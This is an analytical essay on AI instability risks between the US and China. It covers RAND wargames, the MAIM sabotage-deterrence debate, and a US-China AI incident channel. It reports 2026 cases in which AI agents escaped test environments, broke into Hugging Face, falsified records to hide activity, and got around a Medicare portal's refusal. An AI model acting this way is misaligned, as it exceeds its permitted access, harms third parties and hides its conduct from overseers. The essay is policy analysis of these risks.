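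RAND has also designed Breakwater, a game in which players explore when a country might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's AI progress, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays, too little to estimate how often real leaders would attack.

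### What a game can show about real leaders

*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) distinguishes games that teach people from games that answer questions. Some games of the second kind explore a new problem, while researchers run others many times to draw inferences from them. RAND's exercises are mostly exploratory. Girven counts 52 runs across nine scenarios and describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness".

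Exploratory games are good at revealing problems but poor at showing how often something would happen. If experienced officials managing a simulated cyberattack discover that nobody knows how to shut down a city's robots, a single run is enough to show that the government needs a plan. But if real cabinets would order a strike in 30% of such crises, a set of six runs would contain no strikes about 12% of the time.

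The results also depend on who played. RAND counted 50 participants across the four runs of Robot Insurgency. Only 17 were current or former government officials, and 11 of those were in the same run. The other 33 were analysts. RAND invited many of them because they already worked on AI or had shown interest in it, so they may have taken the threat more seriously than an ordinary cabinet would. The officials in all these games were also mostly American or playing with American assumptions, even when they played the Chinese side.

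Players in a simulation don't lose a city or an election if they guess wrong. This could make them more reckless than real leaders, or more willing to admit doubt and try diplomacy. It is hard to know which effect is larger.

Using AI players would make it practical to run a game thousands of times, but the results would be about AI rather than officials. Panda and Reddie discuss experiments by Kenneth Payne of King's College London, in which three leading models played against one another and used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. League and Dawson (2026) had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute. They say nobody yet knows the answer to the question in their title, *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* When Lamparth and colleagues had older OpenAI models play the Hoover game, the models matched the human experts on about half of the 21 possible actions.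 But it made no significant difference whether the simulated players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths, so this method won't reveal much about how a particular president would behave.

The RAND exercises also make it easier to identify the attacker than it would be in a real crisis. In Robot Insurgency, the players spent the first turn arguing about who had attacked them, and then the organisers told them. The players didn't have to consider whether the organisers were mistaken or lying. A real president would receive the same information as one agency's assessment, perhaps disputed by another, and some of the advisers who had blamed China would probably still do so.

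## Threats of sabotage and the search for a clear threshold

The players in RAND's exercises had to work out a response to a rival's AI project during the crisis. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to decide on a response in advance and make sure their rivals know about it. Under their March 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence should expect other states to sabotage its project before it succeeds, and so has little reason to try.

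Their premise is that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival kept control of it, since the rival could use it to dominate everyone else, and losing control of it might endanger everyone, including the rival. They expect powerful states to resort to sabotage even if nobody recommends it, so MAIM is partly a forecast and partly a set of proposals for making the situation less dangerous.

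The escalation ladder runs from espionage to covert sabotage, such as degrading a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centres, then to missiles and bombs, and finally to attacks on targets that have nothing to do with AI. Even the higher rungs have some precedent. Iranian missiles have hit Amazon data centres and knocked American military systems offline, according to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, that a state could also cut off a rival's chips, perhaps for years. But a large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and Rendall and colleagues fear that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

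To keep confrontations low on the escalation ladder, Hendrycks and colleagues want rivals to explain the ladder to each other and build data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Rivals should also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that milder sabotage stops working. If neither hackers nor saboteurs could disrupt a project, only the threat of a missile strike would remain, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* calls dangerously unstable. Inspections would eventually supplement spying.

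All of this assumes that each side can see roughly how far the other has got.

### A threat that needs a warning

Nuclear deterrence depends much less on warning. A state with missile submarines can wait until bombs have exploded on its territory, which is about as clear as a signal gets, and still retaliate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a condition for when an enemy would attack such a state anyway. Let V be the attacker's gain from a successful first strike, π the probability that the strike destroys the victim's weapons, D the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I the cost of the attack itself. Attacking pays only if:

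V > (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

Suppose D is 1,000 and I is 10. If the strike has a 90% chance of success, the attacker needs a prize worth more than about 122, compared with more than 9,100 if the chance is 10%. Submarines keep the chance of success low, so they deter an attack even if nobody would see it coming.

On this account, a race to AGI has no equivalent of the submarines, because the first state to build AGI and keep control of it would dominate the others so completely that they couldn't punish it. Fearon would dispute that, since he expects nuclear retaliation to remain possible. But a government that accepts MAIM's premise has to stop its rival before it builds AGI, which it can only do with warning.

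The threat must also spare a rival that behaves well. Let h be the probability that a state sabotages a rival that has started an intelligence recursion, and f the probability that it sabotages one that hasn't. Suppose that sabotage always stops the project and costs the rival S, and that a completed recursion would be worth G. The threat then deters the rival only if:

(h − f) × S > (1 − h) × G

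If S is 100 and the state attacks whenever it sees an indicator that appears in 90% of real recursions and 10% of innocent projects, the threat outweighs any prize worth less than 800. If the rival learns to hide the indicator in all but 30% of real cases, the threat outweighs only prizes worth less than about 29. A state that attacks innocent projects as often as real recursions deters nobody, because avoiding recursion no longer makes a rival safer.

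### What observers might miss

Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either the United States or China could tell a sprint to superintelligence from an ordinary project in time. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), he imagines a scenario in which China stockpiles chips for a nationwide cloud service, and Washington mistakes this for a sprint to superintelligence and activates its sabotage plans.

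Chips, computing power and data centres are poor proxies for AI progress, as DeepSeek's success suggested. Arnold would also track new algorithms, new model architectures and ways of learning from less data. These additions would improve the list, but they are also the hardest for outsiders to see.

He also worries that a breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and that development will spread across too many places to watch. The United States alone has at least a dozen laboratories working on frontier models, some with several sites. For now, dispersal seems the least serious of his objections, because the largest projects still need enormous data centres. It would matter more if developers learned to train leading models on many small clusters.

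Spying can make a confrontation worse. An agent who copies a laboratory's research plan to judge its progress has also stolen the plan, and the victim can't know whether the agent's government wanted to judge the progress or use the plan. Each side may then learn less about the other, because laboratories that fear theft will tighten security and a state that fears sabotage may spread false information to make its AI look weaker than it is.

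Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden advances make conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, which would create these problems with or without MAIM. This reply works for spying, because intelligence services already watch foreign AI laboratories as part of their job and would do so even if nobody had proposed MAIM. It is less convincing for false alarms, because a false alarm does more harm if a government has already promised to act on it.

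### Recursion as a threshold

In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis looks for a threshold that could support a threat of sabotage. A rival must be unable to get the forbidden result without crossing the threshold, other states must be able to monitor it, and both sides must understand where it is. He thinks MAIM falls short on all three requirements.

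Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM has a usable threshold. They agree that "AGI" would be too vague, but they think sabotage would clearly be justified if a rival state had a huge fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI without people. This makes clear what a rival must not do, at least in the extreme case, but it doesn't explain how anyone outside would know that the fleet was at work.

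Even insiders might not agree on when it had started. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a gradual change in which AI first speeds up programming, then works more and more independently until it can do research itself. One company researcher expected a fivefold speed-up from AI that assists people and a three- to fivefold speed-up from AI that handles whole parts of a project, so someone who measured only speed could not tell those stages apart.

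The researchers were split on whether governments should set red lines, but almost all favoured more transparency. Of the 20 who gave a clear view on whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research, half expected companies to keep them internal and a fifth expected a public release. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, so they may not be typical. Still, if people who build these systems expect change to be gradual and hidden from the public, a foreign intelligence service is unlikely to see a clear threshold.

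The phrase "fully autonomous" also leaves a loophole. A company could have one person approve each new model and deny that its AI was working alone. Abecassis expects a state to use "salami slicing", advancing in steps each too small to justify an attack. A ban on any use of AI in AI research would close the loophole, but every leading laboratory would already be violating it.

Thresholds based on what a model can do have a similar problem. The original paper lists highly sophisticated cyberattacks and expert-level virology among its critical capabilities, alongside autonomous AI research. Since then, American companies' models have escaped from tests and attacked outsiders, as TechRadar notes, and no government is publicly known to have sabotaged a laboratory in response. This suggests that states can let a frightening capability arrive without treating it as a trigger, though it doesn't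 prove that they would ignore a recursion.

### How much time a recursion would leave

Abecassis also considers recursion a dangerously late threshold. A rival that has already deployed AI systems able to build their successors may be very close to a decisive advantage, and some people think recursion could move too fast for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which would give rivals "plenty of time to disrupt".

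Months would be enough time for a government to launch a cyberattack it had already prepared, but the government would first have to discover that the recursion had started. If an intelligence service had a 50% chance per year of discovering a recursion, it would find 75% of two-year recursions before they ended, but only 29% of six-month ones, some of them in the last few weeks. The reply therefore succeeds if the recursion takes years, but not if it takes a few months and the rival keeps secrets well.

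MAIM may also fail if progress is too slow. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might not notice a very fast takeoff, while a very slow one might never give the United States a large enough lead to be worth attacking. Sabotage makes most sense at speeds in between. Nobody knows whether the real speed would fall in that range, and two governments could easily guess differently.

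Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the inspections and other transparency measures that MAIM encourages would let states agree on earlier thresholds. Abecassis finds this circular because the threat of sabotage would give a state the leverage to demand inspections, but without inspections the state can't tell when to carry out the threat.

A state with very good spies could threaten sabotage before it has formal inspections. If Chinese intelligence has penetrated the American laboratories as deeply as the Harrises believe, China could base a threat on what it already sees and use that threat to demand inspections. The United States probably couldn't do the same, because it sees less of China's laboratories. It therefore has reason to want mutual inspections, but also to suspect that China would accept them only if it were hiding something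 elsewhere.

### Can a vague threshold deter?

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. A precise one can even help a rival, because it shows how far the rival can safely go.

Suppose an AI project has ten steps. If everyone knows that the eighth will trigger an attack, the project can take the first seven at no risk. If its leaders instead think the trigger is equally likely to be any of the ten, stopping after three steps carries a 30% risk of attack, and stopping after seven carries a 70% risk. Cautious leaders might then stop much earlier than if they knew which step was the trigger.

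A vague threat can also be easier to believe. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth recalls Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither can credibly threaten to burn them both to death, but either can behave in ways that make an accidental fire more likely. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance". A government that would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country's data centres might still convince that country that continuing its AI project could lead to war.

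Hendrycks and Khoja cite cyberattacks as evidence that vague thresholds work. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive attack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

The fact that rivals have left the grid alone is weak evidence that the threat of retaliation deters them, because they gain little from causing a blackout in peacetime. If they would have left it alone 90% of the time without the threat and 99% of the time with it, the likelihood ratio is only 1.1. Russia's record supports the analogy slightly more. Its hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015 but have not done so in the United States. However, Russia was already fighting Ukraine, so fear of American retaliation may not explain the difference.

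The analogy also compares a visible act with a hidden one. Governments might argue about who caused a national blackout or whether it was serious enough to justify a response, but they would know it had happened. An intelligence recursion is more like the hacking that might precede a blackout. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had been inside some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years. The threat of retaliation did not stop these intrusions, and the victims took years to notice them.

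Delaney's example of a vague threshold has the same limitation. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its jets would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, and this uncertainty probably makes its pilots more careful, but NATO can see the jet on radar. Abecassis mentions Taiwan, where the United States deliberately leaves its response to a Chinese invasion unclear, but an invasion would also be impossible to miss. In both cases, a rival is unsure how the other side will respond but can expect it to notice.

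If the state making the threat would notice only 30% of the steps that should trigger an attack, a rival that takes seven of the ten steps faces a 21% risk of attack instead of 70%. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a vague threshold can still deter, but they haven't shown that it can do so when it is also hard to observe.

They also compare their threshold to the word "reasonable" in law, which constrains people even though it has no precise definition. Courts can apply it because they hear evidence from both sides after the event, whereas a government considering sabotage would have to decide before the danger arrived, with evidence from only one side.

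### Whether the race is to blame

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, see no obvious point at which a state should attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats their warning that rivals would watch each other with near-paranoid intensity and that the result could be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

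Hendrycks and Khoja again blame the race. If superintelligence threatens a state's survival, they argue, a frightened state may attack on poor evidence even if it has never heard of MAIM, and an agreed ladder at least gives it something milder to do first. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose that missing a real recursion causes 100 units of harm, wrongly bombing a data centre also causes 100, and wrongly corrupting a training run causes 5. If a justified attack causes no harm, bombing makes sense only when the probability of a real recursion is above 50%, but corrupting the training run makes sense above about 5%. A government with both options can therefore respond to weak evidence without starting a war.

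It is harder to say what the target would learn from the milder attack. Hendrycks and Khoja write that a rival can learn from early escalations that it has crossed a line, and that MAIM doesn't depend on anyone knowing who was responsible. An anonymous attack might make a project less attractive, but the target can't learn from it whose line it crossed. Engineers might even blame a failed training run on a software fault. If the attacker admits responsibility, the message is clear, but the target also knows whom to retaliate against.

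The argument that the race is to blame also assumes that states are already afraid. Mazarr sees little sign of such fear in the United States or China. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, and most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual competition in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. A public commitment to attack at an uncertain threshold could create the fear that MAIM would then have to manage. In the first-strike game, such a commitment would raise each side's estimate of the chance that the other was about to strike.

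Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that this calm won't last once superintelligence looks close. They may be right, and governments would then benefit from having discussed the ladder beforehand. But governments can talk about what frightens them without promising to attack.

### If sabotage only causes delay

A state that could destroy a rival's programme for good would need only one reliable warning. Abecassis doubts that sabotage would destroy a programme permanently. Developers monitor training closely and can restore a version of the model saved before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI, but both projects continued at a slower pace. Rehman and colleagues add that neither country could hit hundreds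 of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

If each act of sabotage delayed the project by only six months, the attacker would have to notice every time the project recovered. With an 80% chance of noticing each recovery in time, it would have only about a 33% chance of catching all of the first five. MAIM would need a dependable series of warnings, and the rival would learn from each attack how to hide its next attempt.

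Rehman and colleagues also question whether the threat would deter at all, since a state that halted its AI programme to avoid sabotage would lose about as much as one whose programme was sabotaged. This seems too strong, because under MAIM a state could keep its ordinary AI industry as long as it avoided a recursion, and so would still have something to lose. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even a state determined to continue would have to spend money on protection instead of research, which would slow it down.

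Delaney tries to put a number on whether the threat would work. He supposes that the United States is ahead and asks three questions:

- Would China expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence? He gives this about 70%.
- If so, would China carry out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months? About 60%.
- If so, would the United States back down rather than risk a world war? Also about 60%.

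Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6) that sabotage slows AI in the way MAIM predicts. The same figures give a 17% chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. So for every three cases in which sabotage works, there would be about two in which the United States kept going after a serious attack, and some of those might become wars.

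These figures are one person's judgements. Raising each by ten percentage points would increase the chance of success to 39%, and lowering each by ten would reduce it to 15%. The first two figures also depend on China having warning. Delaney expects China to watch American AI closely, but notes that influential people there are more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. They could therefore receive an accurate report of a recursion and not believe it mattered.

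### A threshold that outsiders can see

Abecassis would move the threshold to something easier to monitor, such as the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. States would forbid the necessary equipment, which they can detect through satellites and purchase records, instead of trying to identify the moment when research becomes dangerous.

A rule forbidding huge data centres would produce a clear signal, because finding one would be excellent evidence that someone had broken the rule, even though it is poor evidence of a recursion. The rule would also restrict innocent projects, since a hospital system or a chatbot company might need the same computing power. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI.

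A low limit would also have been easier to adopt earlier. Companies and governments now own more than 20 million frontier AI chips, so a low limit would require them to switch off equipment they have already paid for. A higher limit would let existing data centres keep running, but better algorithms could eventually make a recursion possible below it. States could lower the limit over time, but someone could refuse each time.

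Hendrycks and Khoja come close to this position when they suggest using transparency to support earlier thresholds. They still differ from Abecassis, mainly about what should come first. They expect the threat of sabotage to lead states to negotiate, while Abecassis wants a threshold that states can monitor before anyone relies on the threat.

### Doing without a threshold

If no threshold is clear enough, a government can try to rely less on having one. Mazarr proposes what he calls a Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. The United States would also gather as much intelligence as possible, keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and protect its infrastructure and society against attacks, accidents and misuse.

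Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, published in April 2026, is similar. They want the United States to make the AI industry more resilient and also to develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) makes an economic case for resilience. He measures a country's success as its gains from AI minus the costs of accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that loses the race to advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it handled those costs better.

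Resilience requires less precise warning than a strike does, because it helps against many dangers and does little harm if none of them arrives. It also makes a hasty attack less attractive by reducing the harm from a missed recursion. If missing a recursion is nine times as bad as striking wrongly, a strike is justified once the probability of recursion exceeds 10%. If resilience makes the two errors equally bad, the threshold rises to 50%, and a single ambiguous report that would have justified an attack is no longer enough.

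This depends on resilience reducing the damage. Mazarr thinks it would, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, with years between some discoveries and their practical use, so rivals would have time to adapt to each advance. If a recursion instead produced a decisive advantage within months, better protection for power stations might make little difference. Such protection also wouldn't stop a rival from losing control of its own AI, which could harm countries that had taken no part in the race.

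A rival might misread the preparations too. Hendrycks and Khoja would conclude that a state had confirmed its hostile intentions if it hardened its AI projects and refused to negotiate even after milder sabotage. Frelinger and Mueller, however, would make such projects resilient as a matter of course. If Washington followed the Rideout strategy while Beijing believed in MAIM, Chinese officials could see the United States dispersing and protecting its data centres and conclude that it was preparing a bid for dominance.

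Mazarr would offset this with promises and transparency, but he also suggests hiding parts of the AI infrastructure. China could not easily check a promise of restraint from a state that was hiding its data centres, even if it hid them only because it feared an attack.

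## AI incidents with no clear author and the channel for explaining them

A rival's AI could also attack a country without anyone in the rival's government ordering the attack or knowing about it. Officials used to encounter this problem mainly in exercises such as RAND's Robot Insurgency. In the summer of 2026, four American companies admitted that their models had broken into other organisations' computers. In the best-documented case, the victim had gone to the police before the public learned who was responsible.

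The victim was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach) dates the first recovered action of the campaign to 9 July. The intruders entered Hugging Face's main systems on 11 July, and the company shut them out two days later. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had run the campaign (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. They had escaped from a closed environment during a test of their hacking skills.

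From outside, the Hugging Face breach would have looked like the work of an organised and patient team. VOA, the American government's broadcaster, cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents took part and tried to hide their activity by falsifying records. Investigators usually take teamwork and concealment as signs of human attackers. But the agents were only looking for a solution to a test problem, according to OpenAI's account in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*. Investigators could not have guessed that motive from the damage.

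A full explanation took nearly seven weeks from the first recovered action. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis the same day. OpenAI had seen warning signs weeks before the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and its own training may have accidentally encouraged some of the behaviour. OpenAI needed that long even with complete access to its own records, which a foreign government would not have.

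### Why the first traces look alike

An intrusion by an AI agent could be a state's attack, a crime, a test that went wrong, or a working system that didn't follow its instructions. The last two can overlap, as they did at Hugging Face, so the example below calls both runaway AI.

Suppose a power company finds an intruder in its network, and its investigators initially think criminals are the most likely culprits. They then learn that an AI agent carried out the intrusion, as would be the case in half of criminal intrusions, half of state intrusions and all intrusions by a runaway AI. After a week, nobody has demanded money, which would happen only 20% of the time with criminals but 90% of the time with a state or a runaway AI.

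| Evidence so far | Criminals | Foreign state | Runaway AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intrusion | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| An AI agent did it | 55% | 27% | 18% |
| No demand for money after a week | 21% | 47% | 32% |

The figures are invented, but they show how a foreign state can become the main suspect without any evidence pointing to it specifically. The silence mostly rules out criminals, but it doesn't help distinguish a state from a runaway AI, because both would be equally silent. If the investigators had not known to consider runaway AI, they would now put the probability of a state attack at 69%.

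The incidents of 2026 make a wrongful accusation a little less likely, because investigators now know of an innocent explanation. They also give a guilty government a better excuse. A state could use AI agents to break into an enemy's power grid and, if the enemy caught the agents, blame a careless laboratory.

Identifying the model behind an incident would not show who was responsible. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that Chinese state hackers had used its model Claude in an espionage campaign, so an American model in a victim's network is not proof that Americans were using it. A Chinese ministry that found OpenAI's agents in its computers would have to ask whether OpenAI had lost control of them, whether a customer had sent them, and whether the American government had known.

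A text from CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that rivals who deeply mistrust each other could easily mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

### How long it took to find the cause

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, but the Australian government did not notice when, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* explains that the agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. When the portal refused to give it some of the information, the agent found a way around the refusal.

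OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェント、オーストラリア政府の医療統計ポータルに不正アクセス* (2026). It was reviewing old tests because of the Hugging Face incident, and might otherwise never have found the breach. On 1 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, and did not mention the breach. OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, in an email to a public mailbox for reporting security flaws.

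Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that staff checked the mailbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the agency responsible for cyber intelligence, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. The government was confident that it knew what the agent had done only after a technical briefing that day, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach a day later.

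The briefing came 96 days after the intrusion. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the intrusion and another 30 to report it, and the Australian government then took 12 to find out what the report meant. OpenAI attributed its 30-day delay in reporting to "validating and investigating the facts". That is a reasonable aim, but a government that suspects an attack can't wait a month for a perfect account.

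The other cases also became public through the developers involved. Mynavi News reports that Google admitted its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems without permission. CNN covered Meta's case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic examined four incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Its testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

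| Developer | Victim | Date of the intrusion | Who identified the developer publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Three companies | May | Google, on 18 September |
| OpenAI | Australian government websites | 18 June | Albanese, on 23 September, after OpenAI's email |
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July | OpenAI, on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Outside organisations, in four incidents | During security tests | Anthropic, between 30 July and 9 September |
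| Meta | Another company | During testing | Meta, by August |

The table would omit any intrusion that a developer never noticed, or noticed and kept quiet about, so it can't show that developers always own up. The victim would probably have recorded such an intrusion as an unsolved crime or as the work of a foreign state.

Nobody treated any of these intrusions as an act of war. The harm was small, and the companies and governments involved were on friendly terms. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Marles described the information in the Australian portal as not particularly sensitive and stressed that nobody had asked the agent to break in. A Chinese official would have less reason to assume there was no malicious intent if the same agent had entered a Chinese hospital network during a dispute over Taiwan.

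An AI system can also cause trouble by misleading its own side. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a Chinese state television report, relays a CNN story that the American military had prepared to board a merchant ship because intelligence wrongly suggested it was carrying nuclear material. Just before the operation, officers looked more closely at the intelligence report and found that an analyst had written it with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. If the boarding had gone ahead, the ship's owners and their government would have had to guess at the reason.

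### Outages without an attacker

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. People suspected a common cause, but the Associated Press's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the failures. Microsoft ruled out AI as the cause of its own outage.

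Clusters of serious outages happen by chance more often than people expect. If outages came at random, once a week on average, five would fall within a single calendar week in about one year out of six. An analyst who remembered only the bad week would overestimate how suspicious it was.

Some of the outages might also have shared a harmless cause. Organisations were hurrying to patch security flaws that AI had found, and hasty patches can cause outages. The American director of national intelligence blamed the NSA's outage on this kind of patching. If a government counted such failures as five independent indicators, it could become nearly certain of an attack that never happened.

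The summer intrusions at Hugging Face looked like a deliberate campaign, and they were a campaign, but no person had planned it. The November outages were several accidents that looked a little like a campaign. On the evidence so far, an official who had learned from the summer to suspect runaway AI would have been wrong in November.

### From Woodside to Shenzhen

The idea of an emergency line for AI is older than any of these incidents. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and the Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating such a line. The two governments agreed to hold talks on AI.

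Those talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and went badly. Four people who attended told the newspaper that the Chinese delegation dismissed American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and quickly changed the subject to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, thought Chinese officials naturally saw any American proposal to limit a technology as a trap. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes the meeting as preparatory, with no major agreement.

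Six months later, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal" and advised the incoming Trump administration to continue the talks, but it showed little interest.

That changed in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company restricted access to it. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in Washington and Beijing had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel before Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May. After the visit, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to government talks on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

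Mythos was an unusual political signal because it worked before anyone had suffered a disaster. Officials could see what the model might do to banks, hospitals and government databases. Anthropic's decision not to sell it widely made the warning more convincing because the company was giving up revenue, although withholding a product because it is too powerful is also good advertising.

Mythos also suggested to people in Beijing how far ahead the Americans were. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department under Biden, said many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". That might have made China's leaders keener to talk about shared dangers or to catch up. The evidence doesn't show which effect was stronger.

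Each side also explained the other's interest in talks in a way that flattered itself. Remler doubted that China was behind by choice, and the Los Angeles Times noted that Beijing might plead weakness to win concessions. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared China was pulling ahead. If an offer to talk can look like weakness, a government may hesitate to make one even when it is sincerely worried.

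Plans for US-China AI talks in September became public on 21 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face breach. Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described plans for an emergency line and an understanding on major risks such as runaway agents. The summit ended on 25 September with an agreement to create the incident channel.

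### What the two governments have settled

The White House announced the channel in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China published its own version the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines of both, which match closely except that the American version uses "SI", for Trump's preferred term "super intelligence". Each version has a single sentence on the channel, committing the two countries to establish "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

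Later statements add little. Just before the November meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) compared them and found that they omitted the most important details.

| Question | What the governments have said publicly |
|---|---|
| Will there be a channel? | Yes |
| What counts as an incident? | Nothing beyond Bessent's phrase "serious incident" |
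| How soon must a government send a notice? | Swiftly, according to Bessent, but with no deadline |
| Who will staff the channel? | Nothing |
| What must the other side do after a notice? | Nothing |
| Must companies report incidents to their government? | Nothing in either announcement |

It is unclear whether the channel is running. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told Chinese television in early October that he understood it was. But Bessent spoke on 10 November only of an agreement to establish it, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

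The missing definition matters because experts differ on which incidents would require a notice. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian breach would have required a notice under Triolo's trigger but not Chan's.

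A low threshold would produce many notices about trivial break-ins, and officials might stop reading them carefully, as NASA engineers stopped worrying about damaged seals. With a high threshold, an agent could sit in a foreign network for weeks, and no one would have to explain it until it broke something. A state preparing an attack would behave the same way. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, suggests that at least the most serious cases, such as those affecting nuclear command, should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

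A government can't send a notice about an incident it hasn't heard of. Triolo points out that both countries would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States is some way from having such rules, given the gaps in California's and New York's AI laws. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement produces "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds.

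The Australian case suggests roughly how much a reporting duty would help. If the law had required OpenAI to tell Washington within a day of discovering the breach, and Washington had told Canberra at once, the notice would have arrived about 55 days after the intrusion instead of 84. Most of the delay came before OpenAI knew about the breach, so companies would also have to monitor their own agents much more closely.

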